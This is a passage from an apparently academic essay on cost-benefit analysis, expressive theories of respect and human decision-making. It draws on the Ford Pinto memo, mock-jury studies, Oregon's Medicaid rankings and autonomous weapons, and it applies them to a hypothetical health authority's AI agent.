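The case became famous because of a Ford memo that weighed the cost of preventing fires against the value of the lives saved. The change would have cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million in total. Ford put the benefits at $49.6 million, counting each death at $200,000. In the popular version, which MacCoun repeats in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Ford relied on this calculation when it decided not to spend $11 on each Pinto, although it expected the change to prevent almost two hundred deaths.

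Viscusi, drawing on the law professor Gary Schwartz's 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, says that the memo dealt with fires in cars that roll over, whereas Grimshaw was in a car that another driver hit from behind. Ford prepared the memo because it expected a new federal safety rule. The memo's total is also too large for the Pinto alone, since $137.5 million at $11 each would pay for 12.5 million vehicles, roughly four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built. Viscusi says that Ford took the $200,000 figure from court awards, while other accounts trace it to the safety regulator's own estimate of what a road death cost society.

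These details affect what the memo expressed, because a company arguing with a regulator about a national rule is doing something different from one secretly deciding to let its customers burn, even if both write down the same numbers. Blackburn holds that we need to know the principle behind a decision before we can read an attitude into it, and on that view the public judged Ford's attitude too quickly. This doesn't clear Ford of making a dangerous car, but it does make the memo poor evidence of why Ford made it.

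General Motors had a similar document. In 1973 an engineer called Edward Ivey calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car, again valuing each death at $200,000. He added that a human fatality was "really beyond value, subjectively", but the attitude he professed played no part in his calculation. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against the company after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car.

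Viscusi repeated Ivey's calculation with a value of $7 million a life, about what economists were using by the time of the trial. The benefit rose from $2.20 to $77 a car, so moving the tank would easily have passed the test. This is the best case for defenders of cost-benefit analysis, because a proper price would have led to the safer car. But one juror told a reporter, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," and no price would answer that complaint.

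### What mock jurors punished

Viscusi reported two experiments, in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) and *Punitive Damages* (2002), that tested whether a company would fare better if it did the analysis properly. Almost 700 jury-eligible American adults each read one version of a case. In the versions compared here, a car company could have spent $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, to change an electrical system and prevent ten expected deaths, which works out to $4 million per death. The company left the design alone, people died, and courts awarded the families $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

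| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

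The company that valued lives most highly, at $3 million each, paid the most. Viscusi suspects that this figure acted as an anchor, a number that people start from and feel they have to exceed. He also thinks jurors judge in hindsight, comparing a dead person with a cheap part when they should compare the risks and costs the company faced beforehand.

MacCoun doubts that hindsight explains the differences, because everyone in the experiment knew that people had died. The company's basis for its decision varied, and MacCoun suggests instead that ordinary ideas about blame may conflict with those of risk analysts. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, finds the result striking but points out that the research judges jurors by whether their awards would deter companies efficiently, when punitive damages are also meant as retribution.

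The figures support a weaker conclusion than that people hate to see a life priced. Most participants wanted to punish even the company that had done no analysis, so the pricing can't have been their main objection. Participants also read that this company "did not believe" the risk would be significant, whereas the companies that did the analysis knew the risk and went ahead. People may have been punishing those companies for knowingly taking the risk rather than for pricing lives. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a company that expected ten deaths and rejected the change without putting a price on them.

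The last row is more encouraging for people who make such decisions. When participants learned that the company had used its studies to choose other changes that might save more lives for less money, the median award fell back to $1 million. The share who wanted to punish the company also fell, from 85% to 76%, but with only about a hundred people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

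In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar (2004) criticises the book that collected these and similar studies. He notes that Exxon paid for much of the research while it was fighting an enormous punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* spill. He also objects that the mock cases were very short and left out arguments that a real defendant would make. Real awards of this kind are rare. Florida's courts made about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of them, fewer than two a year, were in product cases.

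Companies may have learned to avoid written analysis of safety. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch that it linked to at least 13 deaths. Viscusi searched the 315-page report that the company had commissioned and found no economic study of safety. It did describe the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nodded that something should be done while knowing that nobody would do it. Viscusi thinks the earlier verdicts had taught the company to avoid written analysis, but he infers this from the sequence of events, so it may not be the whole explanation. Still, the company did not show more respect for the people who drove those cars by leaving out the analysis.

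He proposes that courts should stop plaintiffs from using a company's cost-benefit analysis against it if the analysis followed federal methods and used the government's value of a statistical life. The company would lose this protection if it rejected a safer design that the analysis favoured. An institution that gives such decisions to an AI agent will need to consider a similar protection, since the agent's logs could look to a jury much like the Pinto memo. Without one, the institution could easily avoid the problem by deleting the logs.

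### The tragic question

Martha Nussbaum's criticism would hold even if every price were correct. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she distinguishes two questions a person may face when choosing. The obvious question is what to do. The tragic question is whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question, but it can't raise the tragic one and often hides it, because identifying a winning option suggests that no further question remains.

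Nussbaum argues that recognizing when every option wrongs somebody has a practical use, because it gives people a reason to ask how the situation arose and how to prevent it from happening again. Elsewhere she gives the example of the Indian state of Kerala, where poor families kept their children out of school because they needed the wages. The state arranged flexible school hours and provided a midday meal, which made up for much of what the children would have earned. Calculating whether a given family should send its daughter to school or to work would not have led anyone to change the school hours.

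A consequentialist would reject the premise, because on their view choosing the best available option is right and can't also wrong anyone, however sad the choice is. Even people who disagree with this may think Nussbaum is too critical of the arithmetic. The health authority needed it to learn how many lives its £6 million could not save. The same numbers show that £12 million would pay for both the full screening programme and the six patients' treatment, so the calculation can help to answer the tragic question once someone has asked it, though Nussbaum's point is that the method gives nobody a reason to ask.

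### Scores without prices

The philosopher John Tasioulas extends this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He thinks computer scientists, like economists, tend to treat ethics as a matter of prediction and optimisation. His main example is Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, whose book *Human Compatible* he reads as assuming that the right action is whatever best satisfies human preferences. Tasioulas objects that this view could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough bloodthirsty Roman spectators wanted it. People's preferences may also come from prejudice, false information or getting used to oppression.

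Tasioulas also denies that there is always a best option. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery, yet there may be no best career overall among those open to them. Philosophers test whether two careers are equal, when neither is better, by imagining that one paid an extra £100 a year. If the careers were equal, the extra money would settle the choice. For most people it wouldn't, so the careers are not equal. Tasioulas calls such options incommensurable. A single score cannot represent them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

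Tasioulas uses bail as an example of what gets lost. In *Noise*, a book about unwanted variation in human judgment, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein treat a bail decision mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. Tasioulas replies that a judge also has to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependants. Two judges who weigh these differently may both be reasonable, so some of the "noise" would not be error. But a defendant jailed because he drew the stricter of two reasonable judges has a fair complaint, and Tasioulas accepts that consistency matters here. Where several options are reasonable, an institution can choose between them by a fixed rule without claiming that the result is the best one.

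An agent that scores outcomes by expected deaths rather than money avoids some of these criticisms. It doesn't infer anything from the wages of people who needed the work, and it has no reason to protect the rich more than the poor. Nobody could accuse it of treating a person as something for sale. Anderson's objection still partly applies, because respect for a patient isn't a quantity to be increased, whether the unit is pounds or lives. The lions example is still a problem for any agent that adds up everyone's gains and losses. A rule that removed certain options before the agent ranked the rest would solve this, but it would require deciding which options to remove.

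Leaving money out of the score also doesn't eliminate exchange rates. Suppose the health authority's agent gives some credit for the six patients' comfort and prefers C, screening with end-of-life care, as long as the care costs less than £300,000, but switches to A above that. Since £600,000 of screening prevents one expected death, the agent is treating the care as worth as much as preventing half an expected death. Ford's staff wrote their figure down, where a lawyer could find it and the public could be angry about it. The agent's figure may have emerged from its training without anyone choosing it, and the board will learn it only by varying the options in this way and seeing when the agent's choice changes.

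Nussbaum's criticism applies fully to the agent. The agent would report that C had scored highest, and the board could approve C without ever discussing whether the authority had failed the six. Someone would have to ask the agent separately which claims C leaves unmet and what it would cost to meet them. Meeting them would cost another £6 million, which the board could at least request before next year's budget.

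## The view that only outcomes matter, with reactions counted among them

Many consequentialists agree that abandoning six dying patients sends a message, and that a health authority should care about it. They think the message matters because of its effects on people. An agent that ranks options by outcomes can include those effects in its scores. Consequentialists also warn that acting to send the right message can leave fewer people alive. Cass Sunstein holds both views.

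### How a message changes behaviour

Sunstein once argued that a society might insist on a law against discrimination for what it expressed, even without knowing whether it helped anyone, as Matthew Adler recounts in *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000). By 1996, in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein had backed away from this view. He used the example of emissions trading, which lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Some critics object that the permits treat clean air as an ordinary good with a price. Sunstein was unpersuaded by this objection if trading could save billions of dollars and protect the environment just as well.

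Sunstein still thought that what a law expresses can change how people behave. Cities rarely fine people for not cleaning up after their dogs, but many owners obey the law anyway, partly because it gives passers-by the confidence to complain. He considered such effects on behavior the right kind of reason to care about a law's message.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams has described two ways this can happen. First, a law can give people a focal point, an obvious solution that each expects the others to choose. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing. Each would like to go first, but both would rather wait than crash. If they misjudge what the other will do, they may both wait or they may collide. A give-way sign solves the problem even when no police are there to enforce it, because each driver knows what the other will expect.

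The other is that a law gives people information. In McAdams (2000), *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law*, the information is about what other people approve of. Smokers may infer from a smoking ban that more of their neighbours mind the smoke than they had realised. Most people want others to approve of them, so some will stop smoking in public even if nobody enforces the ban.

People also learn from a health authority's choices. Under option A, the authority spends everything on screening and offers the six nothing. Anyone invited for screening could reasonably wonder what the authority would do for them if they turned out to have an illness that was expensive to treat. A is meant to screen 20,000 people and prevent 10 expected deaths. If news of the six kept 2,000 people away, and the authority could not recover the money, A would prevent 9. Option C, which keeps a tenth of the budget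 for the six's end-of-life care, would also prevent 9 if nobody stayed away. If 8,000 people stayed away under A, it would prevent 6 expected deaths, no more than option B, which continues the six's treatment.

An outcome-only agent would therefore need to forecast attendance, but not to judge whether abandoning the six is disrespectful. If it predicted that nobody would stay away, this argument against A would no longer apply.

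### Adler and the meaning of official acts

In his article, Adler asks whether the meaning of an official act could ever matter for its own sake. He builds a list of everything that might plausibly make such an act right or wrong, starting with preference utilitarianism, according to which the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. He then adds other accounts of what is good for people, goods besides welfare, constraints on how we may treat one another, and principles that apply only to governments. At each stage he checks whether the list now includes linguistic meaning as a moral consideration in its own right.

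Under Adler's test, a consideration depends on linguistic meaning only if all acts without such meaning rate the same on it. Suffering fails this test because silently pushing someone downstairs causes more suffering than silently walking past them, though neither act has linguistic meaning. According to Anderson and Pildes, the rule against lying is almost the only item on Adler's list that passes. Adler concludes that what officials say may matter a great deal, but normally because of its effects. A preference utilitarian, for example, would agree that an official must make a certain statement if doing so would best satisfy people's preferences.

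On this view, courts can still consider what a law expresses. As Koppelman notes, Adler accepts that judges are often badly placed to trace a law's effects, so its meaning may be a useful proxy for the harm it is likely to do. For the same reason, an AI agent that is poor at predicting humiliation might do better by following a rule against demeaning people than by estimating the harm each time.

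Anderson and Pildes reply that Adler has confused expression with communication. They imagine white emergency workers who prefer to resuscitate white victims after a disaster. The workers express contempt for the black victims without intending to communicate anything. Stating an attitude can even interfere with expressing it. A well-meaning state that put up signs at public toilets saying that Jews were welcome might express embarrassment about their presence.

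They also think Adler's list was bound to miss how we take considerations such as welfare and desert into account, which is what they care about. They compare his argument to listing all the kinds of number, finding that multiplication isn't among them, and deciding that it has no place in mathematics.

In his rejoinder, *Linguistic Meaning, Nonlinguistic "Expression," and the Multiple Variants of Expressivism*, Adler (2000) agreed with their suggestion that the two sides had not addressed the same question. His original article was only about linguistic meaning, and he had said there that he was neither attacking nor endorsing theories about other kinds of expression. He thought that, with one possible exception, their reply had not weakened his argument.

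Adler seems to be right about this, but it also limits his argument. The authority can stop treatment for the six without saying anything to anyone. Even if everything in Adler's article is correct, the authority might still wrong the six by the attitude it showed.

The two sides do disagree about attitudes that a state openly communicates. Anderson and Pildes think that once a state has told a group that it holds them in contempt, and the group has understood, its relationship with the group is already worse, however the group's members feel about it. Adler counts only the further effects of the message, as the case of King Rex showed. Anderson and Pildes find it bizarre to hold a state accountable for everyone's attitudes except its own.

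A consequentialist could easily concede this point by adding contemptuous relationships to the list of bad outcomes. Anderson and Pildes would still object to trading off one insult against others.

### Why bother?

Blackburn thinks consequentialists can explain even this objection without any special idea of expressive harm. He compares it to speed limits, which we have because fast driving injures people. A court can convict a speeding driver without showing that he hurt anyone or even made an accident more likely, because he broke a rule that is justified by its consequences. A rule against official reasoning that denies people equal standing could work the same way. Blackburn says any classical utilitarian could accept such a rule, especially one who recognises how much our sense of our own worth depends on how others see us.

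He calls expressive harm a "mongrel" doctrine because it mixes the language of harm with the idea that some reasons are simply impermissible. He does not claim that every rule against such reasons rests on consequences, since some may rest on rights or on what we owe each other. He argues that courts can enforce the rule without settling what it rests on.

Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, sums up the challenge as "Why bother?" One of his two main answers is that stigma can be deserved. A criminal may deserve the stigma of punishment, and a society that refused to impose it would show indifference to his victims. Strudler says that a consequentialist can tell us only to produce the best amount of stigma, and can't explain who should bear it. This overlooks that the effects of stigma depend on who bears it. Stigmatising criminals may deter crime, whereas stigmatising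 innocent people at random would frighten everyone without deterring anyone.

Strudler's second answer is better. He imagines a judge deciding whether to strike down a segregation law. The judge fears that society isn't ready and that striking down the law would cause unrest and more wrongful stigma in the long run. Strudler argues that whichever way the judge rules, he has already failed to show equal respect, because he is willing to let the law stigmatise some people now so that others will suffer less later.

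The obvious reply is that the judge would also be failing people if he ignored those who would suffer later. They too are victims of racism, and they could fairly ask why the judge's own innocence should matter more than what happens to them. Strudler has to say that the judge would be responsible for what he upheld in a way he would not be for what other people did afterwards. Many people believe this, but consequentialists deny it.

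Strudler extends the argument to Blackburn's rules. Someone who chooses rules by their consequences must be willing to consider whether a segregation law might produce the best results, and Strudler thinks that merely taking this possibility seriously expresses contempt. That seems too strong, because a historian or a defence lawyer might have to consider it too. Strudler also overlooks how Blackburn's proposal would work in court. A judge who follows a rule against segregation doesn't reopen the question in each case. The people who chose the rule did consider it, but they could do so once, in general terms, without deciding anyone's case.

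An institution could divide the work between its board and an AI agent this way. The board would adopt a rule against abandoning patients because of the rule's long-run effects, and the agent would simply follow it. As long as those effects continued to support the rule, the result would look the same to one of the six as if the board had adopted it out of respect.

### Secret contempt

We can separate the two approaches with a case where the attitude is bad but the effects are not. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients with equal prospects. The doctor could fairly toss a coin, but he gives the bed to the white patient because he despises the other man's race, and nobody will ever find out. One patient lives and one dies, as would have happened with a coin toss.

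In Anderson and Pildes's view, the doctor plainly wronged the man who died. A consequentialist who judges each act separately can say that the doctor is dangerous to have on the ward, but not that this choice was wrong. Blackburn's approach supports the more natural verdict that it was wrong, since a rule against choosing patients by race would surely have good effects.

The usual reason for applying the rule even when breaking it would do no harm is that people can't be trusted with exceptions. If doctors could break the rule whenever nobody would find out, many would misjudge when that was, and some would use it as an excuse. This reason depends on human weakness, so the consequentialist case for holding an agent to the rule would be weaker if the agent could reliably predict which secrets would stay secret. On the expressive view, the agent's reliability would make no difference.

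The example gets worse if the same software breaks a thousand ties a year, always against the same group. The number of deaths would be the same as if it had tossed a coin each time, so an agent that counted only total deaths would not detect anything wrong. Consequentialists can avoid this problem by counting an unequal distribution of deaths as a worse outcome, and many would, but that doesn't help with a single tie.

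An outcome-only agent could also avoid bad reactions through secrecy. If A is wrong only because bad publicity would keep people away from screening, the authority could choose A and keep quiet about it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted this implication, writing in *The Methods of Ethics* that an act might be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. Bernard Williams later called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Consequentialists usually answer that secrets come out and then do more damage. That is often true, but this answer makes honesty with the six depend on the chance of a leak.

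The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue against giving any principle weight apart from its effects on people's welfare. In the earlier example of petrol rationing, we would rather divide drivers by number plate than by race because of what the choice expresses. Suppose that dividing them by race would save each driver a small sum. If our objection has any weight of its own, we would still choose number plates if the sum were small enough, and we would then be making every driver worse off for the sake of a principle.

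Kaplow and Shavell count people's feelings about fairness as part of their welfare. If drivers would rather give up the money than be sorted by race, sorting them doesn't make them better off. Their argument therefore applies only where people don't mind or don't know. Defenders of expressive norms can say that the norms exist for those cases, such as the doctor who kept his contempt to himself. But these defenders have to accept that they would sometimes reject something that benefits everybody.

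### Offence that rests on a mistake

In the opposite case, people take offence at an action that expresses nothing bad. Suppose the authority closes a ward because the wiring is dangerous, and local people believe it did so because most of the patients were immigrants. They are wrong, but they are upset, and 500 of them stop seeing a doctor.

An outcome-only agent would count the distress and the missed appointments in full. It would first try to explain about the wiring, which is cheap. If nobody believed the explanation, it might spend money on a temporary ward with no medical purpose. Anderson and Pildes would deny that the authority had insulted anyone, but they would still want it to care about the missed appointments, because they think officials should consider a policy's cultural effects once they have made sure it expresses the right attitudes. The practical difference may therefore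 be small, though only the outcome-only agent would treat unfounded offence as seriously as justified offence of the same intensity.

The difference grows when the offence comes from prejudice. Some patients may be distressed if a black nurse treats them. If all distress counts, theirs is a reason to send a white nurse, though perhaps one that other effects outweigh. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, tried to avoid this by excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. But then someone has to decide which attitudes disqualify a preference, and the list would look a lot like a set of expressive norms.

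### The rule of rescue

Consequentialists object that concern for what actions express leads to more deaths. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named one of the most common forms of this concern the "rule of rescue". People throw ropes to the drowning and send search parties into the snow without first asking whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. Jonsen saw the same impulse behind transplants and artificial hearts, and he asked whether it should limit attempts to assess medical technology by its costs and benefits.

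One defence of the rule based on outcomes is that we may all feel safer living among people who would come and look for us. But for that reassurance to justify a rescue, it has to be worth as much as the lives the money could have saved. The people screening would have saved are harder to picture than the six, but they have no less reason to want help.

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, has considered the rule of rescue. In 2006 most members of its citizens' council wanted NICE to make some allowance for rescue in exceptional cases. NICE decided against this in its 2008 guidance because other patients might then go without the care they needed.

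### Oregon's list

Oregon shows what can happen when a government tries to ignore the rule. In 1987 the state stopped paying for most transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income people, so it could spend the money on basic care for more people. That December a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died while his family was still trying to raise $100,000 for a bone marrow transplant. The case drew national attention, and Oregon decided it needed a systematic way to set priorities.

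A state commission then ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness. For each pair, it estimated how much the treatment improved a patient's life, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, and how many years the improvement lasted. It divided the cost by the product of these two numbers, and pairs with lower results ranked higher. The doctor and researcher David Hadorn discussed four of the results in a 1991 article.

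| Treatment | Improvement | Years it lasts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a damaged tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 |
| Splints for a jaw disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $99 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 |

All four treatments cost about $120 for each year of full health. When the commission counted the decimals, tooth capping ranked just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the woman, and jaw splints ranked just above surgery for appendicitis. The arithmetic makes some sense, since the price of one operation for ectopic pregnancy would pay for about 105 capped teeth. But few people think that 105 capped teeth matter as much as a woman's life.

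The commission published this draft in 1990, withdrew it after an outcry, and started again. For the new list, it sorted treatments into broad categories, with those that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top, and moved individual treatments by hand when their positions looked wrong. Hadorn attributed the trouble to a conflict between cost-effectiveness and the rule of rescue. He thought people can't stand by when they see a dying person who could be saved, and that any health care plan has to respect this.

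David Eddy, another doctor who studied health policy, had a different explanation. He argued that Oregon's poor data and overly broad treatment groups were more at fault than cost-effectiveness analysis itself. Strictly speaking, nobody on the list needed rescuing, because the commission was ranking treatments for future patients it could not identify. People may also have objected because they don't think any number of small benefits can equal the value of saving a life. That would be an objection to how outcomes are added up rather than to what the list expressed.

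The commission's next list did meet an objection about meaning. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve it, saying the list rested partly on the idea that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. The quality-of-life scores came from a telephone survey, and many respondents had never had the conditions they were rating. Oregon changed its method, and the scheme began in 1994.

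A consequentialist can conclude from this that officials lost years to a dispute about how a list looked. They can also conclude that a ranking does no good if the public won't accept it, so anyone who cares about outcomes should have predicted the outcry and designed the list differently.

### Sixty thousand lives

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 ways of preventing early death in the United States, including medical treatments, safety measures and pollution controls. Americans were spending about $21.4 billion a year on these and preventing about 56,700 deaths. Tengs and Graham calculated that the same money could prevent about 60,200 more deaths a year if it were spent to prevent as many as possible.

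They took estimates of each measure's cost and effect from published studies, and estimated how widely it was already in use. They then worked out which combination would save the most lives for the same total spending. The gain comes from huge differences in the cost of saving a life. If one measure saves a life for $100,000 and another for $10 million, moving $10 million from the second to the first loses one life and saves a hundred.

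The estimate has serious limits. Tengs and Graham could include only measures with enough data, so the 185 are not a representative sample. No single body controls the $21.4 billion, which belongs to companies, hospitals, drivers and many public bodies. The calculation also leaves out benefits other than lives saved, such as illness avoided. Lisa Heinzerling, one of the critics of cost-benefit analysis in the previous section, pointed out that most of the environmental rules in the data had never come into force. Politicians were therefore wrong to cite the study as proof that environmental rules were killing 60,000 people a year, because abolishing rules that never took effect would free no money.

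The figure doesn't measure the harm done by expressive concern either, because governments spend inconsistently for many reasons, including lobbying, ignorance, and agencies that never compare their budgets. Some of the 60,200 deaths may result from standing by people we can see, but we can't tell how many. The study does show that lives can depend on comparing costs, and people who refuse on principle to compare them should be able to say whom their refusal protects.

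### What an outcome-only agent would do with the £6 million

Both kinds of consequentialist would reject B, because it prevents four fewer expected deaths than A, unless they expected an extraordinary reaction to the alternatives. Those who worry about sacrificing better outcomes for gestures would see B as an example of the rule of rescue. They would tell the authority to publish its reasons and keep to its decision, even if the families of the six appeared on television. Those who put more weight on reactions would ask whether the campaign might end the screening programme altogether, as public anger ended Oregon's first list. If it might, a concession to the families could save lives.

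The choice between A and C depends partly on how much good the £600,000 of end-of-life care would do. Suppose each person saved by screening lives another ten years, and each of the six has three months left. Even if perfect care turned those months from worth nothing to them into full health, it would add only 1.5 years of good life in total, while spending the money on screening would add ten. Counting the families' grief would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. So A is better, unless it would keep more than about 2,000 people away from screening.

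A cheaper version of C does much better. Spending £60,000 on screening would add one year of life. Spending the same sum on care for the six would add the equivalent of a year if it made their last months two-thirds as good as healthy ones, and any comfort to their families would then make care the better option. An outcome-only agent could therefore recommend decent, inexpensive care for the six, which is close to what the expressive theory supports.

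The agreement depends on the six being able to benefit. If they were all unconscious, had no relatives and would never be in the news, the agent would see no benefit in looking after them and would spend the last £60,000 on screening. Anderson and Pildes could still object to leaving them without any care.

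## The view that some decisions owe people a human decision maker

Suppose the health authority's agent meets every requirement an expressive theory could have. It sets aside enough money to look after the six patients, records the authority's duty to them as its reason, and writes each a considerate letter. Some philosophers would say that the authority has still wronged the six, because no human decided what would happen to them. They think some decisions require a kind of respect that an AI agent can't give, however well it models what its choices express.

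### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026) defends this view in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She thinks something would be missing even if an AI system always reached the conclusion human experts would have reached.

Her argument starts from the duties that come with roles. Doctors have duties to their own patients that they don't have to strangers, judges have duties to the defendants in their courts, and citizens have duties to one another. People often have no time to take back control from a weapon or a self-driving car, but a judge passing sentence has the time and already has a relationship with the defendant.

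The duties in these relationships include recognition respect, a term Susienka takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means accepting that someone's standing as a person limits how one may treat them. People don't have to earn this respect.

Susienka then argues that when the stakes are high, recognition respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person must endorse this judgment for this patient or defendant, knowing what it will do to their life. A doctor who reads out the software's conclusion without endorsing it herself has only reported a decision. Recognition respect is also missing when an organisation spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. Many writers on AI and responsibility ask whom to blame when a system makes a mistake, but Susienka worries about a gap in responsibility that exists even when the system makes no mistake.

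She accepts that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she thinks they aren't conscious of themselves and don't share the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for one another. Even if a machine could take responsibility for a decision, she would still ask whether we should let it decide, because it doesn't have the obligations that people have to one another. Sending every defendant to the same machine would treat them all alike without anyone recognising them.

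She also objects that AI systems reason from data about other people, when each of us deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This objection is too broad, because it also applies to acceptable human judgments. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 30% chance of success is reasoning from other people's cases too, and this doesn't insult the patient. An agent that has read the patient's whole file may also know more about him than a doctor who has only ten minutes to see him.

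Susienka thinks the person who hands over the decision loses something too. She takes from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding the idea that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Judges who have to impose a harsh sentence themselves may begin to doubt the law, but they have less reason to think about it if they only pass on a result from software. She fears that citizens who leave such decisions to software will stop feeling responsible for their society and lose the ability to run it.

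This may be her most useful point for the health authority. Board members who had to tell six people that their treatment was ending might well ask why the budget was only £6 million. Nussbaum worried that a calculation would hide this kind of question.

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even when the AI would be correct. She expects these cases to involve liberty, health or close relationships, but wants the public to decide which ones qualify.

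The weakest step is the one from respect to weight. Suppose two judges listen equally carefully and pass the same fair sentence, but only one lies awake over it. Susienka thinks such a decision should not leave a judge cold, and perhaps the judge who sleeps soundly is a colder person, but it's hard to see how he has wronged the defendant. She can reasonably demand that he listen, think about what prison would mean for her, be ready to change his mind, and justify the sentence to her as one person to another. An AI agent might be able to listen, in some sense. But if Susienka is right about what machines lack, it can't answer to the defendant as a fellow human being, and this seems to me the part of her argument that survives.

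### Weapons that choose their targets

A similar argument has a longer history in debates about war. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can find possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and that is complex enough to leave some doubt about whom it will attack and why. Such weapons have since killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified the targets, and people knew only that everything in the selected area would be dead.

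Sparrow bases his objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we intentionally do to someone, even in war, should show an attitude to him as a person and not just to the situation. Soldiers who check whether a man is a combatant before they fire acknowledge that he might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow's objection doesn't depend on machines making mistakes either. He thinks they might identify tanks, warships and aircraft more reliably than people do, at least in limited areas.

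In its strong form, the objection is that nobody has this relationship with the people an autonomous weapon kills, because nobody decided that they in particular should die. Sparrow recognizes that the objection works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, who may have the right relationship with the victims. Officers already use weapons without knowing whom they will kill, such as cruise missiles fired at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away and landmines that kill whoever steps on them. But the more defenders of autonomous weapons praise the machine's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it is for them to call it a tool that carries out somebody's intention.

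Sparrow therefore has a second argument, which applies even if the robot is a tool. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no suffering and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow believes most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. If so, officers who send one show disrespect even if they don't feel it, and he thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

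In a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue that autonomous weapons don't differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. They add that sending machines is consistent with respect if the army could permissibly send soldiers but machines would kill fewer civilians.

Their first point is a strong objection to the claim that nobody decides, and Sparrow had already conceded much of it in his example of the missile officer. It is a weaker objection to the argument from convention. Burying a dead enemy and leaving him in a ditch express different attitudes, even though the choice makes no difference to what he suffers. Their second point concerns civilians, but Sparrow also objects on behalf of the enemy soldiers. Still, if the disrespect depends on convention, it is hard to believe that it outweighs many civilian lives. For example, a paramedic who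 tramples on graves to reach an injured man breaks a convention of respect but does nothing wrong.

In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow rejects some common explanations of why certain weapons are evil in themselves. An army can fence off a minefield to keep civilians out, and weapons that everyone accepts also cause terrible suffering. His case therefore depends more on what using a weapon expresses, and the evidence about that is mixed. In the 2013 survey he relied on, 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, but they weren't asked why. When Human Rights Watch asked in 2021, 61% were opposed, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly 40% of all respondents, said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. By Anderson and Pildes's standard, even a majority wouldn't settle what using these weapons expresses.

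Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, moves from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. The comparison with missiles is less convincing at that scale, because a missile officer at least chooses a target and a time. If software plans the whole operation, the last human decision might be an order to take a town, and it is harder to see that order as an act towards each person the machines then kill. Similarly, a health authority that asks an agent about one ward makes more of the decision itself than one that lets the agent run the budget for a year.

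### Agency laundering

An institution can also use a machine to hide a decision it made itself. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) call this agency laundering in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*. They imagine a business owner who wants to replace her older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant, knowing he will recommend that, and then points to his report when the employees complain.

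On their definition, the owner launders her agency when she has the authority to do something, lets another person or process decide it in practice, presents the conclusions as neutral or reliable, and so obscures that the authority was hers. Whether or not the layoffs are justified, she has made it harder for the employees to see who laid them off.

Rubel and colleagues think the Houston school district did this when it used software called EVAAS to decide which teachers to fire. The district repeatedly praised the software as rigorous and reliable. But even if it accurately measured how much pupils progressed, it wouldn't follow that their teachers were responsible. The district's praise drew attention away from the fact that it was firing teachers over results they might not have caused.

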